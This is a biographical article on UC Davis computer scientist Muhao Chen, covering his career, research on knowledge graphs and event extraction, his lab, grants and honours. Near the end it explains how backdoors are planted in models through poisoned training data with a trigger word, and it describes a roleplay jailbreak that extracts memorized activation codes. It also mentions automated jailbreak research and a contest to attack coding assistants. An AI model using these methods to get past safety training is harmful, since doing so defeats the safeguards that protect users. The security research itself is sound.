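# Muhao Chen: career and research, from a UCLA doctorate to a professorship at UC Davis

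## Education and academic posts, 2010 to 2026

Muhao Chen is an associate professor of computer science at the University of California, Davis, where he directs the Language Understanding and Knowledge Acquisition (LUKA) Lab. He works on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that builds systems to understand and produce human language. He received his doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2019 and held posts at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California (USC) before Davis hired him in November 2023. Another Muhao Chen works in mechanical and aerospace engineering at the University of Houston. The computer science bibliography dblp distinguishes the two by number and lists the Davis researcher as *Muhao Chen 0001*.

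Much of his earlier work concerns knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples. Each triple links two entities by a named relation, such as (Paris, capital of, France). A program treats these names only as labels, so it cannot tell from them that Paris has more in common with Lyon than with penicillin. An embedding represents a word, entity or relation as a list of numbers so that a program can compare and combine meanings, and a good set of embeddings gives Paris and Lyon similar numbers. His recent work is mostly about large language models (LLMs), the kind of neural network that ChatGPT runs on. LLMs learn from very large amounts of text to predict and generate language.

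Chen was research faculty at USC and joined the tenure track at UC Davis. American universities appoint research faculty, who hold professorial titles, mainly to do research and usually outside the tenure system. A tenure-track professor is on probation for tenure, a permanent appointment that a university can end only for serious cause.

### Fudan and UCLA

Chen has been interested in computing since high school, according to *New Assistant Professor Aims to Make AI Safe and Secure*, a UC Davis profile from the time he joined the university. In high school he won science competition awards for projects that included an antivirus system and a location-aware search engine. From 2010 to 2014 he studied computer science at Fudan University in Shanghai, where he worked with X. Sean Wang and earned a Bachelor of Science degree.

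He went straight from Fudan to the doctoral programme at UCLA, without taking a separate master's degree. *Muhao Chen*, a staff page from the USC Information Sciences Institute, where he later worked, lists Carlo Zaniolo, Kai-Wei Chang and Wei Wang as the people he worked with at UCLA. In his doctoral dissertation, *Multi-relational Representation Learning and Knowledge Acquisition*, Chen (2019) thanks Zaniolo for advising him throughout the degree and for leaving him free to follow his own interests. The acknowledgements also list Chang and Wang as close collaborators, alongside Mario Gerla. Zaniolo chaired the dissertation committee, whose other members were Junghoo Cho, Yizhou Sun and Yingnian Wu.

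The dissertation draws on eleven publications from 2017 to 2019. Chen is the first author of nine, and Zaniolo co-authored nine, Chang three and Wang two. One of the papers with Wang is about interactions between proteins, so Chen was already working on biological problems as a student.

In the title of Chen's dissertation, "multi-relational representation learning" means making embeddings for knowledge graphs, and "knowledge acquisition" means finding new facts to fill the gaps in them. Chen criticized earlier methods for handling only one graph at a time and only simple facts. He wanted embeddings that would carry over from one graph to another, such as between the French and English versions of the same encyclopaedic data.

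He spent part of four of those years in industry. American technology companies hire doctoral students for paid stints of a few months, usually over the summer, and the internships in Chen's case were:

- 2015: research intern at Teradata Labs in Los Angeles, part of a company that sells database systems
- 2016: software development engineer intern at Google in Mountain View
- 2017: a second internship at Google, this time under a title that added research to software development
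- 2018: research intern at Microsoft Research in Redmond

At least one collaboration between Chen and Google led to a published paper, which appeared in 2018 and covered a system that finds which Wikipedia articles are sub-topics of others. Chen (2019) mentions this joint work with Google's Knowledge Graph project in *Knowledge Acquisition with Transferable and Robust Representation Learning*.

He also taught at UCLA as a teaching assistant in 2015–16, a teaching associate in 2016–17 and a teaching fellow in 2017–18, three successive grades of graduate-student instructor. For 2018–19 he held a Dissertation Year Fellowship, which supports students while they finish their dissertations.

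### The postdoctoral year at Penn

Chen was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Pennsylvania from July 2019 to August 2020. His host was Dan Roth, who leads Penn's Cognitive Computation Group. A postdoctoral fellowship is a temporary research job in an established professor's group for someone who already has a doctorate, usually with little or no teaching, which leaves time to publish and look for a faculty post. Chen, Chang and Roth gave a tutorial at the AAAI conference in 2020 on embeddings that transfer between sources of data.

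The second half of the fellowship fell in the first months of the pandemic. Chen recalls in the Cognitive Computation Group's January 2025 *Interview with Muhao Chen (CCG 2019-2020)* that a few members still spent time in their building on Walnut Street during the campus lockdown, sometimes staying late before a paper deadline.

The interviewer also asked him for advice to the group's current students, and he said to develop good taste in research, a lesson he had learned from Roth. "Doing meaningful research is not about publishing more and more papers," he said. He thought people remember only the first paper on a topic, the best one and probably the last. The advice is about choosing problems, since a paper that enters a crowded topic and is neither the first nor the best contributes little.

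Chen's publication counts fit awkwardly with Roth's advice. In the research statement that mentions Google, he puts his output at over 30 papers. He must have revised that statement after 2019, because it cites papers from 2020 and 2021. UC Davis counted 76 when he arrived there, and in *Research Statement* (2025), written for his tenure evaluation, Chen reports well over 100. Some of this growth is normal when a researcher acquires a lab, and students and collaborators are the first authors on nearly all the 2024 and 2025 papers that dblp lists under his name. His account of his own work also shows an ambition to be first. In the 2025 statement, he takes credit for the first embedding framework to connect knowledge graphs in several languages. That work dates from 2017, two years before he went to Penn, so Roth may have put into words a preference he already had.

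In the interview, Chen said that after leaving the job he still worked with Roth and several past and present members of the group, mostly on reasoning in LLMs and on training models with data made for other tasks. He said they had given tutorials on this research every year since 2020.

### Research faculty at USC

Chen took up his first faculty post in September 2020, as an assistant research professor at USC. The USC Information Sciences Institute page lists the position in the university's computer science department. The institute is a USC research centre, and dblp lists it as his affiliation from 2020.

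American professors normally rise through three ranks, from assistant to associate to full professor. A tenure-track assistant professor does research, teaching and committee work, is paid by the university, and faces a tenure decision after a fixed number of years. An assistant research professor does similar work on different terms, usually teaching less and relying more on outside grants, often for salary as well as for equipment and students. The contract is renewable but does not lead to a tenure decision. Details vary by university.

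Chen founded the LUKA Lab at USC and supervised doctoral students there. His earlier research statement set out plans to work on models that need less hand-labelled data, models that hold up better on unfamiliar data, and applications in biology and medicine. Security was not part of those plans, but he began working on it at USC, and it had become one of his main subjects by the time he left.

### The move to Davis

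Chen left the USC post in October 2023 and joined UC Davis the following month as a tenure-track assistant professor. He kept an adjunct title at USC. This was useful because, as UC Davis reported, his lab would run at both universities until its students had graduated or transferred. The adjunct title is probably also why dblp shows no end date for his USC affiliation.

Chen already had a lab and doctoral students before he moved to Davis. The move mainly gave him the prospect of a permanent job and the regular duties of a department member. He also joined the faculty of the Graduate Group in Applied Mathematics, according to UC Davis' *GGAM Faculty Information*. Graduate groups at Davis draw their professors from several departments.

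In a university profile, Chen said he liked UC Davis because AI was growing fast and "the department is paying a lot of attention to it". He also called Davis "very strong in security and cybersecurity research", which suited his work on the security and privacy of LLMs. According to the profile, he hoped to work with the university's hospital system, its Genome Center, and materials and agricultural scientists.

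This profile is weak evidence of why he moved, since new professors usually praise their employers in university profiles. It also leaves out the obvious attraction of a tenure-track job. The reasons he gave are at least specific to Davis, a university known for agriculture. He also pursued some of these hopes in his 2025 papers, which include one on LLM agents that act as flavour scientists and two on the design of metamaterials, materials whose properties come from their engineered structure.

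### Tenure evaluation and present rank

The University of California divides each professorial rank into numbered steps, which set pay. Davis hired Chen at step 4 of the assistant professor scale. By 6 July 2025, the date of his research statement, he had reached step 6.

He wrote that statement for a tenure evaluation in the autumn of 2025, two years after he arrived at Davis. American universities more often wait five or six years. Chen says in the statement's opening lines that it covers his research since his doctorate in 2019, so his years at Penn and USC formed part of the case, even though neither post had led to tenure. This probably explains the early evaluation. It also fits with his starting at step 4, since Davis was hiring someone with several years of independent work.

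Chen appears to have passed the evaluation. The UC Davis computer science department's online faculty list showed him as an assistant professor in April 2024 and as an associate professor by 11 June 2026. It still showed the new title on 15 July.

Chen's own entry in the UC Davis department directory still gave his position as assistant professor on 20 June 2026, which conflicts with the list. The entry is most likely out of date, since an old title stays on a web page until somebody replaces it. The list deserves more weight because somebody had to change the title there, and the change came in the months after a scheduled tenure review.

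None of these pages gives the date of the promotion. Chen was still an assistant professor in July 2025 and the new title was on the list by June 2026, so the decision came within those eleven months. At the University of California, promotion from assistant to associate professor on the regular professorial track brings tenure. If the list is right, Chen had tenure, or at least the promise of it, by June 2026.

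## Research on knowledge graphs, events and indirect supervision

Before joining UC Davis, Chen mostly researched how to extract structured facts from text and databases when labelled examples are scarce. Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, and in 2020 the largest dataset for teaching a program to put events in order covered only 275 articles. To work around this shortage, Chen transferred knowledge between languages at UCLA, added rules of logic to the training at Penn, and borrowed training data from another task at USC.

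### UCLA: matching knowledge graphs across languages

The English and French versions of Wikipedia grow separately, and so do the knowledge graphs that draw on them. Some links record that "California" and "Californie" are the same entity, but Chen, Tian and colleagues (2016) found that such links covered less than 15% of entities. They introduced a method called MTransE to find missing links in *Multilingual Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Cross-lingual Knowledge Alignment*, which appeared at the AI conference IJCAI in 2017.

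MTransE builds on TransE, a 2013 method for graphs in a single language. TransE gives each entity and each relation a vector, which is an embedding read as a position or a movement in space. In a true triple, the head entity's vector plus the relation's vector should land on the tail entity's vector:

h + r ≈ t

Training starts from random vectors and adjusts them to shrink a number called the loss. For each language, the loss is the total distance by which the known triples miss their targets:

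S_K = Σ ‖h + r − t‖

MTransE adds up this loss for both languages. It also fixes the length of every entity vector at 1. Otherwise training could shrink all the vectors to zero and reach a perfect score without learning anything.

A second loss, S_A, aligns the two languages. It sums a penalty over pairs of triples that people have already matched, such as (State of California, capital city, Sacramento) and its French counterpart. Training minimizes S_K + αS_A, where α sets the weight of S_A. The paper compares five versions of the penalty. In the table, h′, r′ and t′ are the vectors in the second language, and the last column gives the share of English test entities whose correct French match was among the ten nearest candidates.

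| Link between the languages | Penalty for one matched pair | Match in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Same position for entities | ‖h − h′‖ + ‖t − t′‖ | 51.1% |
| Same position for entities and relations | ‖h − h′‖ + ‖r − r′‖ + ‖t − t′‖ | 45.3% |
| One shift v for entities, another, w, for relations | ‖h + v − h′‖ + ‖r + w − r′‖ + ‖t + v − t′‖ | 38.6% |
| One matrix M for entities | ‖Mh − h′‖ + ‖Mt − t′‖ | 59.2% |
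| One matrix M for entities, another, N, for relations | ‖Mh − h′‖ + ‖Nr − r′‖ + ‖Mt − t′‖ | 59.5% |

An example with invented two-dimensional vectors shows why a matrix can do better. In English, Paris is (1, 0), France is (0, 1) and *capital of* is (−1, 1). Paris plus *capital of* equals France, so this triple adds nothing to the loss. In French, Paris is (0, 1), France is (−1, 0) and *capitale de* is (−1, −1), and Paris plus *capitale de* again equals France. The French vectors are the English ones rotated by a quarter turn.

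The first penalty in the table is about 2.83, because each entity lies 1.41 away from its counterpart. Paris would have to move by (−1, 1) and France by (−1, −1), so any single shift leaves a total distance of at least 2. A matrix that sends (x, y) to (−y, x) makes the quarter turn and reduces the penalty to zero. It also sends *capital of* to *capitale de*, which may explain why a separate matrix for relations made so little difference in the results.

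The program can then use the matrix to find a missing link. If English Lyon is at (0.8, −0.6), the matrix maps it to (0.6, 0.8), and the program proposes the French entity nearest that point. In real training the vectors also move, so the simpler penalties can align the two maps, but they may distort each one.

The experiments used 75 or 100 dimensions and English, French and German data about people from DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. The table's figures come from the smaller of two datasets, with about 15,000 entities per language. The best of three older methods, which the researchers adapted from work on word embeddings, reached 45.0% on that dataset. On the larger one, the two matrix versions reached 48.7% and 45.7%, against 38.9% for that older method. In another test, the program classified pairs of triples as matching or not, and the matrix versions were right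 93% to 95% of the time. Wrong pairs outnumbered right ones by three to two, so always answering "no" would have scored 60%.

A place in the top ten is a lenient standard. When the researchers looked up California among the French entities, the method ranked three Californian cities, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Santa Monica, ahead of *Californie*. TransE also has trouble with relations that have several correct answers. If a person has two children, h + r is still a single point, so training pushes the two children towards the same vector.

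In *Co-training Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs and Entity Descriptions for Cross-lingual Entity Alignment*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2018) added a second model that reads a short description of each entity. The two models took turns providing their most confident new links as training data for each other. Between English and French, this method ranked the correct match first for 48.3% of entities, compared with 27.4% for MTransE.

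### Penn: logical rules in the training loss

At Penn, Chen worked on identifying how the events in a text relate to one another. A news story about a typhoon, for example, may mention a storm, a death and some cancelled flights, and a program has to work out which events came first and which were parts of others. If it judges each pair of events separately, its answers can contradict one another. Earlier systems often fixed the contradictions after training, by searching for the most probable set of answers that broke no rules of consistency. In *Joint Constrained Learning for Event-Event Relation Extraction*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) built those rules into the training.

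Take the rule that if A is before B and B is before C, then A is before C. The neural network gives each of these three statements a probability, p. The method treats "and" as multiplication. If the network gives the first two statements probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, it should give the third at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the rule becomes a penalty:

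| log p(A before B) + log p(B before C) − log p(A before C) |

If the network gives "A before C" a probability of only 0.3, the penalty is about 0.88, using natural logarithms. If the probability is 0.72, the penalty is zero. Because the penalty changes smoothly with the probabilities, training can reduce it step by step, which would not be possible with a rule that is simply kept or broken.

The formula takes an absolute value, so it penalizes differences in both directions. Taken literally, the method also penalizes a network for assigning more confidence to A coming before C than to the other two statements. That doesn't violate the rule, since A can come before C without coming before B. A one-way penalty would express the rule better.

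The full loss has three parts:

L = L_A + λ_S L_S + λ_C L_C

L_A penalizes wrong answers on the labelled examples. L_S penalizes violations of symmetry, which requires "A before B" and "B after A" to get the same probability. L_C adds up the penalties for breaking rules about three events, like the one above. The researchers set both weights, λ_S and λ_C, to 0.2.

Some of the rules connect time with parts and wholes. In the typhoon story, a man died before an airline cancelled its flights, and the effect on passengers was part of the cancellations, so he died before the passengers felt the effect. These mixed rules were useful because no large dataset had labels for both kinds of relation. Wang and colleagues trained one network on MATRES, the 275 articles with labels for time order, and on HiEve, 100 news articles with labels for parts and wholes. The rules let the labels for each task help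 train the network on the other.

The scores below are F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines precision (the share of a program's answers that are right) with recall (the share of all the right answers that the program finds).

| Version | Time order (MATRES) | Parts and wholes (HiEve) |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system in the comparison | 76.3 | 57.7 |
| Separate training for each task | 73.5 | 45.0 |
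| Joint training, no rules | 74.6 | 46.5 |
| + rules within each task | 76.6 | 55.4 |
| + rules across the tasks | 77.6 | 58.0 |
| + common-sense knowledge | 78.4 | 59.2 |
| + repair after training (full system) | 78.8 | 59.5 |
| Full system without rules in training | 76.2 | 47.2 |

The lead over earlier systems is modest. The MATRES test has only 827 pairs of events, so 2.5 points is roughly twenty pairs. On HiEve, the researchers left out a 2019 competitor because they could not reproduce its results. The last two rows are better evidence that the rules help. Removing the rules from training lowered the score by 2.6 points on time order and 12.3 on parts and wholes, even though the system still repaired its answers afterwards.

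People had to write these rules by hand, which is practical for "before" and "after" but harder for relations with less regular logic. Chen says in his research statement that he later worked on learning such constraints from data.

### USC: borrowing labels from another task

Entity typing means identifying what kind of thing a name or phrase refers to. Older versions of the task had perhaps a hundred labels. The ultra-fine version has 10,331, from *person* to *flight engineer*, and one entity can have several. Mike Tyson, for example, is a person, a sportsman and a boxer. People had labelled only about 6,000 examples, and just a third of those were for training, so many labels had few examples or none.

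A conventional classifier treats each label as a number in a list, so it cannot use the meaning of a label such as "boxer". *Ultra-fine Entity Typing with Indirect Supervision from Natural Language Inference* (Li, Yin and Chen, 2022) instead turned each label into a sentence. Chen is the last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the lab.

Their system, LITE, relies on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers had already built large datasets for that task. Using them to train a model for entity typing is an example of indirect supervision, which means training a model for one task with labelled data made for another task that has more of it.

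One sentence in the data reads, "Jay is currently working on his Spring 09 collection". To classify Jay, LITE generates a candidate sentence for every label, such as "Jay is a designer" and "Jay is a location". A model trained on inference then scores how strongly the original sentence supports each candidate. LITE keeps the labels that score above a threshold.

Further training on the typing examples teaches the model to score true labels above false ones. For each true label, the program picks a false one at random and applies this loss:

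max(0, score of false label − score of true label + 0.1)

If "Jay is a designer" scores 0.80 and "Jay is a location" scores 0.75, the loss is 0.05, the amount by which the gap falls short of the required 0.1. Once the gap reaches 0.1, the loss is zero. A similar loss teaches the model that specific labels imply general ones, so that "London is a city" supports "London is a location".

LITE reached an F1 score of 50.6. MLMET, the best earlier system, scored 49.1 and had additional training on a large amount of automatically labelled text. Adding 25 million automatically labelled examples to LITE's training lowered its score to 47.4. Many of those labels were wrong. For example, Connecticut was labelled as a cemetery and hash browns as *brown*.

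The inference data helped LITE less than the paper's title might suggest, adding 3.4 points to the 47.2 it scored with the typing examples alone. A model trained only on inference data scored 2.5, too low to be useful. Much of the benefit seems to have come from writing the labels out as sentences.

This is clearest with labels the model has never seen. The researchers removed some labels from the training data, so that 40% of the labels in the test were new. On the new labels, LITE scored 32.9 and MLMET 10.8, although MLMET had access to the full list of labels while generating its extra training data. LITE also did better on labels with only a few training examples. Without further training, it scored 86.6 on another benchmark, OntoNotes, compared with 85.4 for the best earlier system.

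The sentence template sometimes fails. For the phrase "basketball and baseball", it produced the sentence "basketball and baseball is a basketball", and LITE missed the label.

LITE is also too slow for large collections of text, at least in its original form. It has to reread the sentence with each of more than 10,000 candidate labels, which took about 35 seconds per sentence, compared with about 0.2 seconds for an ordinary classifier. However, it can take on a new label without retraining, while MLMET needed over 180 hours to retrain. *Dense Retrieval as Indirect Supervision for Large-space Decision Making* (2023) instead took its indirect supervision from dense retrieval, a search technique that avoids most of the repeated reading by comparing embeddings that can be computed in advance.

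### Prediction shortcuts

A model can also score well without using the text properly. Chen writes that models often "guess" an answer by using prediction shortcuts, which are patterns learned in training that have nothing to do with the passage. His main example is relation extraction, the task of finding how a text relates two entities.

In *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that a leading model often gave the same answer when they hid the context around the two entities. One test sentence concerned a woman named Bibi, who refused her fellow farmhands' demands that she convert to Islam. The model answered that Bibi's religion was Islam, and gave the same answer when it saw only the two names. When the model had answered with a job title, an employer or a person's origin, its first choice stayed the same in more than half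 of cases after the context was hidden.

Their remedy, CoRE, needs no retraining. It runs the model three times: on the full sentence, on the names alone, and on an empty input that reveals which answers the model favours in general. It then subtracts the guesses:

final score = full sentence − λ₁ × names only − λ₂ × empty input

Suppose, with invented numbers and leaving out the last term, that *religion* scores 5 and *no relation* scores 4 on the full sentence, while they score 4 and 1 on the names alone. If λ₁ is 0.5, *religion* falls to 3 and *no relation*, the correct answer, falls only to 3.5, so it now has the higher score.

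On TACRED, a standard benchmark, CoRE raised the F1 scores of two models from 58.8 to 61.7 and from 63.1 to 64.4. On a harder version of the test, the second model rose from 56.4 to 73.6, but that gain overstates the method's benefit. That version kept only the cases where the guess from names was wrong, so subtracting the guess was almost certain to help.

A later paper from Chen's own group, *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2023), reports a less favourable result for CoRE. On sentences with different names swapped in, CoRE scored 61.2, slightly below the unmodified model's 62.3. The researchers explained that CoRE suits tests that give every relation equal weight, and that they had tuned it on ordinary sentences. Their new method, which blurs each name by mixing its embedding with those of similar names, scored 68.0.

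Models also rely on shortcuts when they put events in order. *Extracting or Guessing?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which Chen wrote with Roth and others at Penn, describes a story in which someone sees a doctor and then gets sicker. A model put the sickness first because that is the usual order. The remedy was again to subtract what the model would predict without the context.

LLMs still relied on what they had learned about a name instead of on the sentence they were given. In the 2023 tests, GPT-3.5 was given a sentence saying that Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99 and asked for his relation to Microsoft in that sentence. It chose "founder" over "visitor". It answered correctly after the researchers replaced the names with placeholders and told it that the person could be Gates, Jeff Bezos or Steve Jobs.

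LLMs have changed how people approach these tasks. A user can now describe the labels in a prompt and get an answer without training a model first, but this does not always work well. *GDLLM* (2025) cites a 2023 test in which ChatGPT's best prompt reached 52.4% on MATRES, far below the 78.8% of the Penn system from 2020, though GPT-4o did better than ChatGPT. Task-specific training still helps, and researchers now often apply it to LLMs as well as to older, smaller models. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that on relation extraction, small models trained this way rival the strongest LLMs given only a prompt. In entity typing, according to *Narrative-UFET* (2026), the language models behind most current systems do well on common entities but much worse on rare ones.

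## The LUKA Lab: students, collaborators, grants and honours

Bangzheng Li was an undergraduate researcher in Chen's lab in January 2022, when a journal accepted the LITE paper on entity typing, with Li as lead author. By June 2025 Li was a doctoral candidate in the lab. Jacky Mo, who held two undergraduate research fellowships in 2023, also stayed on for a doctorate.

### From USC to Davis

Chen started the lab at USC, and its website opened on 30 June 2021. On his USC Information Sciences Institute page, he described his research as processing structured data and extracting knowledge from text, with as little human supervision as possible. According to its home page, the LUKA Lab now emphasises the robustness and safety of LLMs, including models that also handle images, and of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. "Knowledge acquisition", the second half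 of the lab's name, fits the earlier research better than the current work. The lab's long-term goal is to build trustworthy learning systems "that help machines understand nature".

When Chen moved to Davis, some students followed him and others finished their degrees at USC. Qin Liu began a doctorate at USC in 2022 and has continued it at Davis since 2024. In spring 2026 Liu was a fourth-year candidate with two papers due to appear at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and four at ACL, the leading NLP conference.

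### Students and graduates

In July 2025 Chen reported nine doctoral students and five PhD graduates. A month earlier, the LUKA Lab's members page listed ten students and two more due to start that autumn. One of the ten, Kyle Chickering, was in applied mathematics, so Chen may have counted only the computer scientists.

All five graduates earned their degrees at USC and went to work for technology companies. Ehsan Qasemi and Wenxuan Zhou were the first to defend their dissertations, in spring 2023. Qasemi went to Oracle, Peifeng Wang to Meta, and Zhou and Nan Xu to Google DeepMind. Chen counts three graduates at DeepMind, but the members page lists the third, Fei Wang, at Google Research, which is also part of Google. Chen supervised Qasemi jointly with Pedro Szekely, and Peifeng Wang jointly with Xiang Ren.

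Yiwei Wang is the only former member listed on that page with a professorship. Wang came to the lab as a visiting scholar after a doctorate in Singapore and is now an assistant professor at UC Merced.

The lab has also hosted around 20 undergraduate and master's students. According to Chen, eight of the undergraduates have been first authors at leading conferences or journals, which is unusual because a first author normally does most of the work. Victoria Graf, then at Princeton, led a 2024 paper on defending models against several backdoors at once (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants through tampered training data). Graf went on to a doctorate at the University of Washington. Amani Maina-Kilaas came from Harvey Mudd College in 2022 through an NSF programme for undergraduate research, went on to MIT, and won a Hertz Fellowship for doctoral study in 2024.

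### Collaborators

Chen's most frequent outside collaborator in recent years is Chaowei Xiao, who specializes in LLM security. Xiao co-authored 14 of the 47 conference papers that dblp lists for Chen in 2024 and 2025. One of them, *AutoDAN*, is about automatically generating jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safety training was meant to prevent.

Chen's connection with Penn continues on a smaller scale. Dan Roth co-wrote three of the 47 papers, and Ben Zhou, who took his doctorate with Roth, co-wrote five. In *Deceptive Semantic Shortcuts on Reasoning Chains* (2024), Chen, Roth and Zhou studied models that jump to an answer through word associations instead of following the steps of the question. Chen's earlier work on relation extraction dealt with a similar problem of prediction shortcuts.

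Hoifung Poon and Sheng Zhang of Microsoft Research work with Chen's group on biomedical models and on models that combine text with images. A 2024 paper with both of them describes a small model for radiology images. Several of the lab's students have written papers with them, including James Y. Huang, whose 2025 paper is about making a trained LLM forget particular information.

Two other collaborations apply language models to specialized material. Chen works on software with Tianyi Zhang of Purdue University. Their 2023 paper with Bonan Kou and others is about summarizing posts on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Chen works on maps with Yao-Yi Chiang. Their *MapQA* (2025) is a set of questions for testing whether a program can find answers in map data. Qasemi, who had defended his thesis two years earlier, is a co-author.

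At Davis, Chen and Zhe Zhao jointly supervise Mo and Rui Cai. Cai led a 2025 paper with both professors on how models that take in text and images can be misled by an irrelevant image when answering a question about text, or by irrelevant text when answering a question about an image.

### Tutorials and the NLP security group

Conferences in the field set aside sessions of a few hours in which researchers teach a topic to their colleagues. UC Davis credited Chen with eight such tutorials when he arrived. After the one on transferable embeddings in 2020, his tutorials included:

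- 2021, ACL: how programs process events in text
- 2022, NAACL: new methods of information extraction
- 2023, ACL: indirect supervision
- 2024, NAACL: security and privacy of LLMs
- 2024, EMNLP: improving LLMs by means other than making them larger

NAACL is the North American counterpart of ACL, and EMNLP is another major NLP conference. The subjects follow his research fairly closely, and security is the most recent.

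His co-presenters on security included Xiao and Leon Derczynski. He had already helped start SIGSEC with them, a special interest group on NLP security within the Association for Computational Linguistics, the professional society that runs the ACL conference. One of Chen's own documents says the group began in 2023, but his 2025 research statement gives 2024.

The earlier date is right, because ACL SIGSEC (2023) welcomed its first members in a message dated 26 October 2023. The message lists Derczynski as president and Chen, then in his last days at USC, as secretary. One stated purpose was to connect computational linguists with information security researchers, who were already working on the link between the two fields. Membership was free, and the group began with a series of online talks. The first was about how much of a text someone can recover from its embedding, which matters to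 anyone who stores embeddings believing that they hide the original words.

The group also promised a research workshop for 2024. The earliest one recorded in the ACL Anthology, the society's archive of papers, took place in 2025, and the archive's page *Special Interest Group for Security* lists 16 papers from it.

### Honours

Most of these honours are either faculty awards, which give a professor money for research, or paper awards, which recognize a single publication and all its authors.

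| Year | Honour | Awarding body | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Best Student Paper, ACM BCB conference | ACM SIGBio | Embeddings for biological knowledge graphs; lead author Junheng Hao |
| 2021 | CRII award | National Science Foundation (NSF) | Embeddings that transfer between sources of data |
| 2022 | Faculty award | Cisco | Robust knowledge extraction |
| 2022 | Amazon Research Award | Amazon | Responsible AI |
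| 2023 | Amazon Research Award | Amazon | Generative AI |
| By 2023 | Keston Exploratory Research Award | Keston Foundation | Work that Chen groups under LLM safety |
| 2023 | Outstanding Paper | EMNLP | Sentence embeddings that are easier to interpret; lead author James Y. Huang |
| 2024 | Outstanding Paper | EMNLP | Whether LLMs can write stories as well as people; lead author Yufei Tian |

Chen received the CRII award, a grant for early-career researchers, in his first year as a faculty member. It supported the line of work that began with matching knowledge graphs across languages.

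Chen had a supporting role in at least two of the prize-winning papers. He is third of six authors on the biological paper, which he wrote with Carlo Zaniolo, Wei Wang and others from his circle at UCLA. He is sixth of eight on the 2024 paper about stories. His student Tenghao Huang is second, and the lab announced the award as Huang's.

In his 2025 statement, Chen lists one EMNLP award among the honours for his research on LLM safety, but neither of the two papers is about safety or security. His security papers and his role in SIGSEC are better evidence of his standing in that field.

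### The Amazon "prize"

The same passage of the statement mentions an "Amazon Trusted AI Prize". This was almost certainly sponsorship for taking part in a contest.

Amazon Science's *Trusted AI Challenge* invited student teams to apply by 1 September 2024 for a competition on the safety of AI models that write code. Amazon picked ten teams and ran the contest in 2025 as part of the Amazon Nova AI Challenge. Five teams built programs to trick a coding assistant into writing malicious or insecure code, and the other five built assistants meant to resist. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) lists CapitalAI, a team from UC Davis, among the attackers.

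Every team received $250,000 in sponsorship and credits for Amazon's cloud services, according to Amazon Science's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* (2025). Davis was not among the four teams that also won cash prizes. The winning teams, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Purdue, each received another $250,000 for their members, and the runners-up, from Prague and Lisbon, received $100,000 each.

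Chen's CV lists the Trusted AI Prize as $250,000, the same amount as the sponsorship. His lab's July 2025 paper on automated attacks against coding models also fits the task Amazon gave the attacking teams. Amazon chose only ten teams worldwide, so getting into the contest was an achievement, but most readers would take "prize" to mean that Davis had won something at the end.

Xiao was the faculty adviser of a rival attacking team from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, according to Amazon Science's *Team SaFoLab*. If Chen advised the Davis team, he competed against his most frequent co-author.

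### Grants

Universities often announce a research grant's full value even when several institutions split the money, so the table lists full values and individual shares separately. The last two rows are Chen's own totals and may include money already counted in the rows above.

| Funding | Project total | Chen's share |
|---|---|---|
| NSF grant on software supply chains, with Purdue | $1.5 million | $370,000 |
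| Amazon sponsorship for the Trusted AI contest | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| All federal and industry research funds, to July 2025 | – | Close to $2 million |
| Unrestricted gifts through faculty awards, to July 2025 | – | $314,000 |

A software supply chain is the collection of outside components that a program depends on. A flaw in one widely used component can expose every program that contains it, and many developers do not know everything their own software includes. The project uses language technology to gather that information. Its funding comes from Proto-OKN, an NSF programme for building public knowledge graphs, so the grant combines Chen's oldest subject, knowledge graphs, with his newer interest in security.

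The UC Davis profile describes the $1.5 million as a grant to Chen before mentioning that it is a joint effort with Purdue. His share is $370,000, about a quarter of the total, which is still a substantial grant for one professor.

Much of his other support has come from American defence and intelligence agencies. UC Davis lists among his funders DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, and IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies. Chen writes in his statement that DARPA's programmes on machine common sense and on knowledge management supported his work on indirect supervision and robustness. DARPA has also funded his research on LLM safety.

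Gifts are usually smaller than federal grants, which pay for a particular project with an agreed budget, but a professor can spend an unrestricted gift on whatever the lab needs, such as computing time or support for a student between grants. The Amazon and Cisco awards probably account for much of the $314,000 in gifts, since Chen says the money came through faculty research awards.

### Publications and citations

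By February 2026, dblp listed 145 conference publications and seven journal articles under Chen's name. The conference publications include tutorial summaries and descriptions of software demonstrations as well as full research papers. The site also listed 162 preprints and similar items, but many are earlier versions of the same papers, so adding the totals would count many papers twice.

In July 2025 Chen reported more than 8,400 citations on Google Scholar and an h-index above 45, meaning that more than 45 of his papers had each been cited more than 45 times. More than 108 papers had at least ten citations. He attributes over a thousand of these citations, from the previous four years, to his work on embeddings for structured knowledge.

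These figures are high for someone six years past a doctorate. They also reflect the size of NLP, a field where researchers publish quickly and cite many recent papers. Nearly all of Chen's publications have several co-authors, each of whom can count the same citations in full.

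## Research and public statements on the safety of language models

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by tampering with its training data. The backdoor stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. Suppose a website trains a filter to catch hate speech, and an attacker adds a nonsense word such as "cf" to some hateful posts in the training data and labels them harmless. The filter works normally unless a post contains "cf", in which case it lets the post through.

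A jailbreak gets around a model's safety training through the input alone. In his UC Davis profile, Chen gave the example of a user who asks the model to play a grandmother telling a bedtime story about a Microsoft 365 activation code. The model may then output a real code that it memorized from the web.

A guardrail is a separate model or filter that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions against safety rules. It leaves the system unchanged, so a company can add one to a model it cannot retrain.

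Chen's group has worked on all three subjects, and it publishes studies of attacks as well as defences.

### Keeping a backdoor out of the main model

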